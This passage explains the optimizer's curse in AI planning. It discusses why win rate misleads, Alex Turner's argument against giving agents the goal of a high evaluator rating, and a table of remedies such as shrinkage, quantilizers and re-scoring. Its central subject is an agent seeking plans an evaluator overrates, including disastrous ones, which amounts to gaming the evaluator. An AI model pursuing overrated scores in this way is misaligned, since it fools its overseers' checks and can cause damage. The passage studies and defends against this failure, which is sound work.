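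Win rate is a reasonable measure for chat answers, where people can say which of two they prefer but not by how much. For a robot, it can be badly misleading. Suppose p = 0.001, N = 100, and a winner with an erroneous score breaks the gripper, which has a value of −50. The winner beats a random candidate about 90% of the time, but its average value is −2.5, while a random candidate with an accurate score is worth 0 on average. An operator who worries about rare damage should therefore judge a rule by average value, as Huang and colleagues do.

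### Should an agent look for highly rated plans at all?

All of these remedies keep a planner that searches for high-scoring plans. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* and related essays in 2022 that designers shouldn't give an agent this goal. If an agent's goal is a high rating from an evaluator, any plan the evaluator overrates serves that goal, even a disastrous one. A more capable agent will find more of these plans, so the evaluator would have to be right about every plan the agent could think of. Turner contrasts a child who values working hard with one who looks for plans his mother would rate as hard work, and only the second benefits from fooling her. Turner would rather build an agent whose goal is the outcome itself.

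One reply is that such an agent still has to predict outcomes and compare plans, so the optimizer's curse applies to it as well. Turner objects only to making a high evaluation the goal, not to evaluating plans. An agent that cares about the outcome has a reason to distrust its own predictions, so it might check a surprisingly good plan or end a search that is likely to turn up overrated ones. But it would still need something like shrinkage or an independent simulator to find out which of its predictions are wrong.

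Another reply is that the argument assumes a very powerful search, whereas a limited search over sensible proposals encounters few of the evaluator's errors. Best-of-16, for example, can make a disastrous plan at most 16 times as likely as it is under the source, however bad the evaluator is. This is a strong answer for a planner with a fixed source and a small N. It is weaker if developers train the source to propose plans that the evaluator scores highly, because training can then shift the source towards overrated plans, much as CEM shifts its distribution between rounds. If training raised the proportion of proposals that are disastrous but always win to 1%, best-of-16 would execute one of them in about 15% of decisions. Turner's warning therefore applies to the training of the proposer as much as to the planner's own search.

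### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Error it handles | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage with one reliability | Inflated forecasts caused by ordinary errors | Wrong choices |
| Shrinkage by group | Larger errors in a known group of candidates | Groups whose errors the operator underestimates, and rare false scores |
| Penalty for disagreement between models | Errors that differ from model to model | Errors learned from shared data |
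| Penalty for unusual candidates | Overrated candidates that look unusual | Overrated candidates that look ordinary |
| Similarity to other candidates | Isolated overrated candidates | Errors that most candidates exploit |
| Re-scoring with a second simulator | Errors specific to the first simulator | Errors that both simulators or their common judge make |
| Quantilizer | Rare false scores that become more likely to win as N grows | False scores that are common in the source |
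| Weighted draw | Large errors on rare candidates, wherever they occur | Errors on a large share of candidates |
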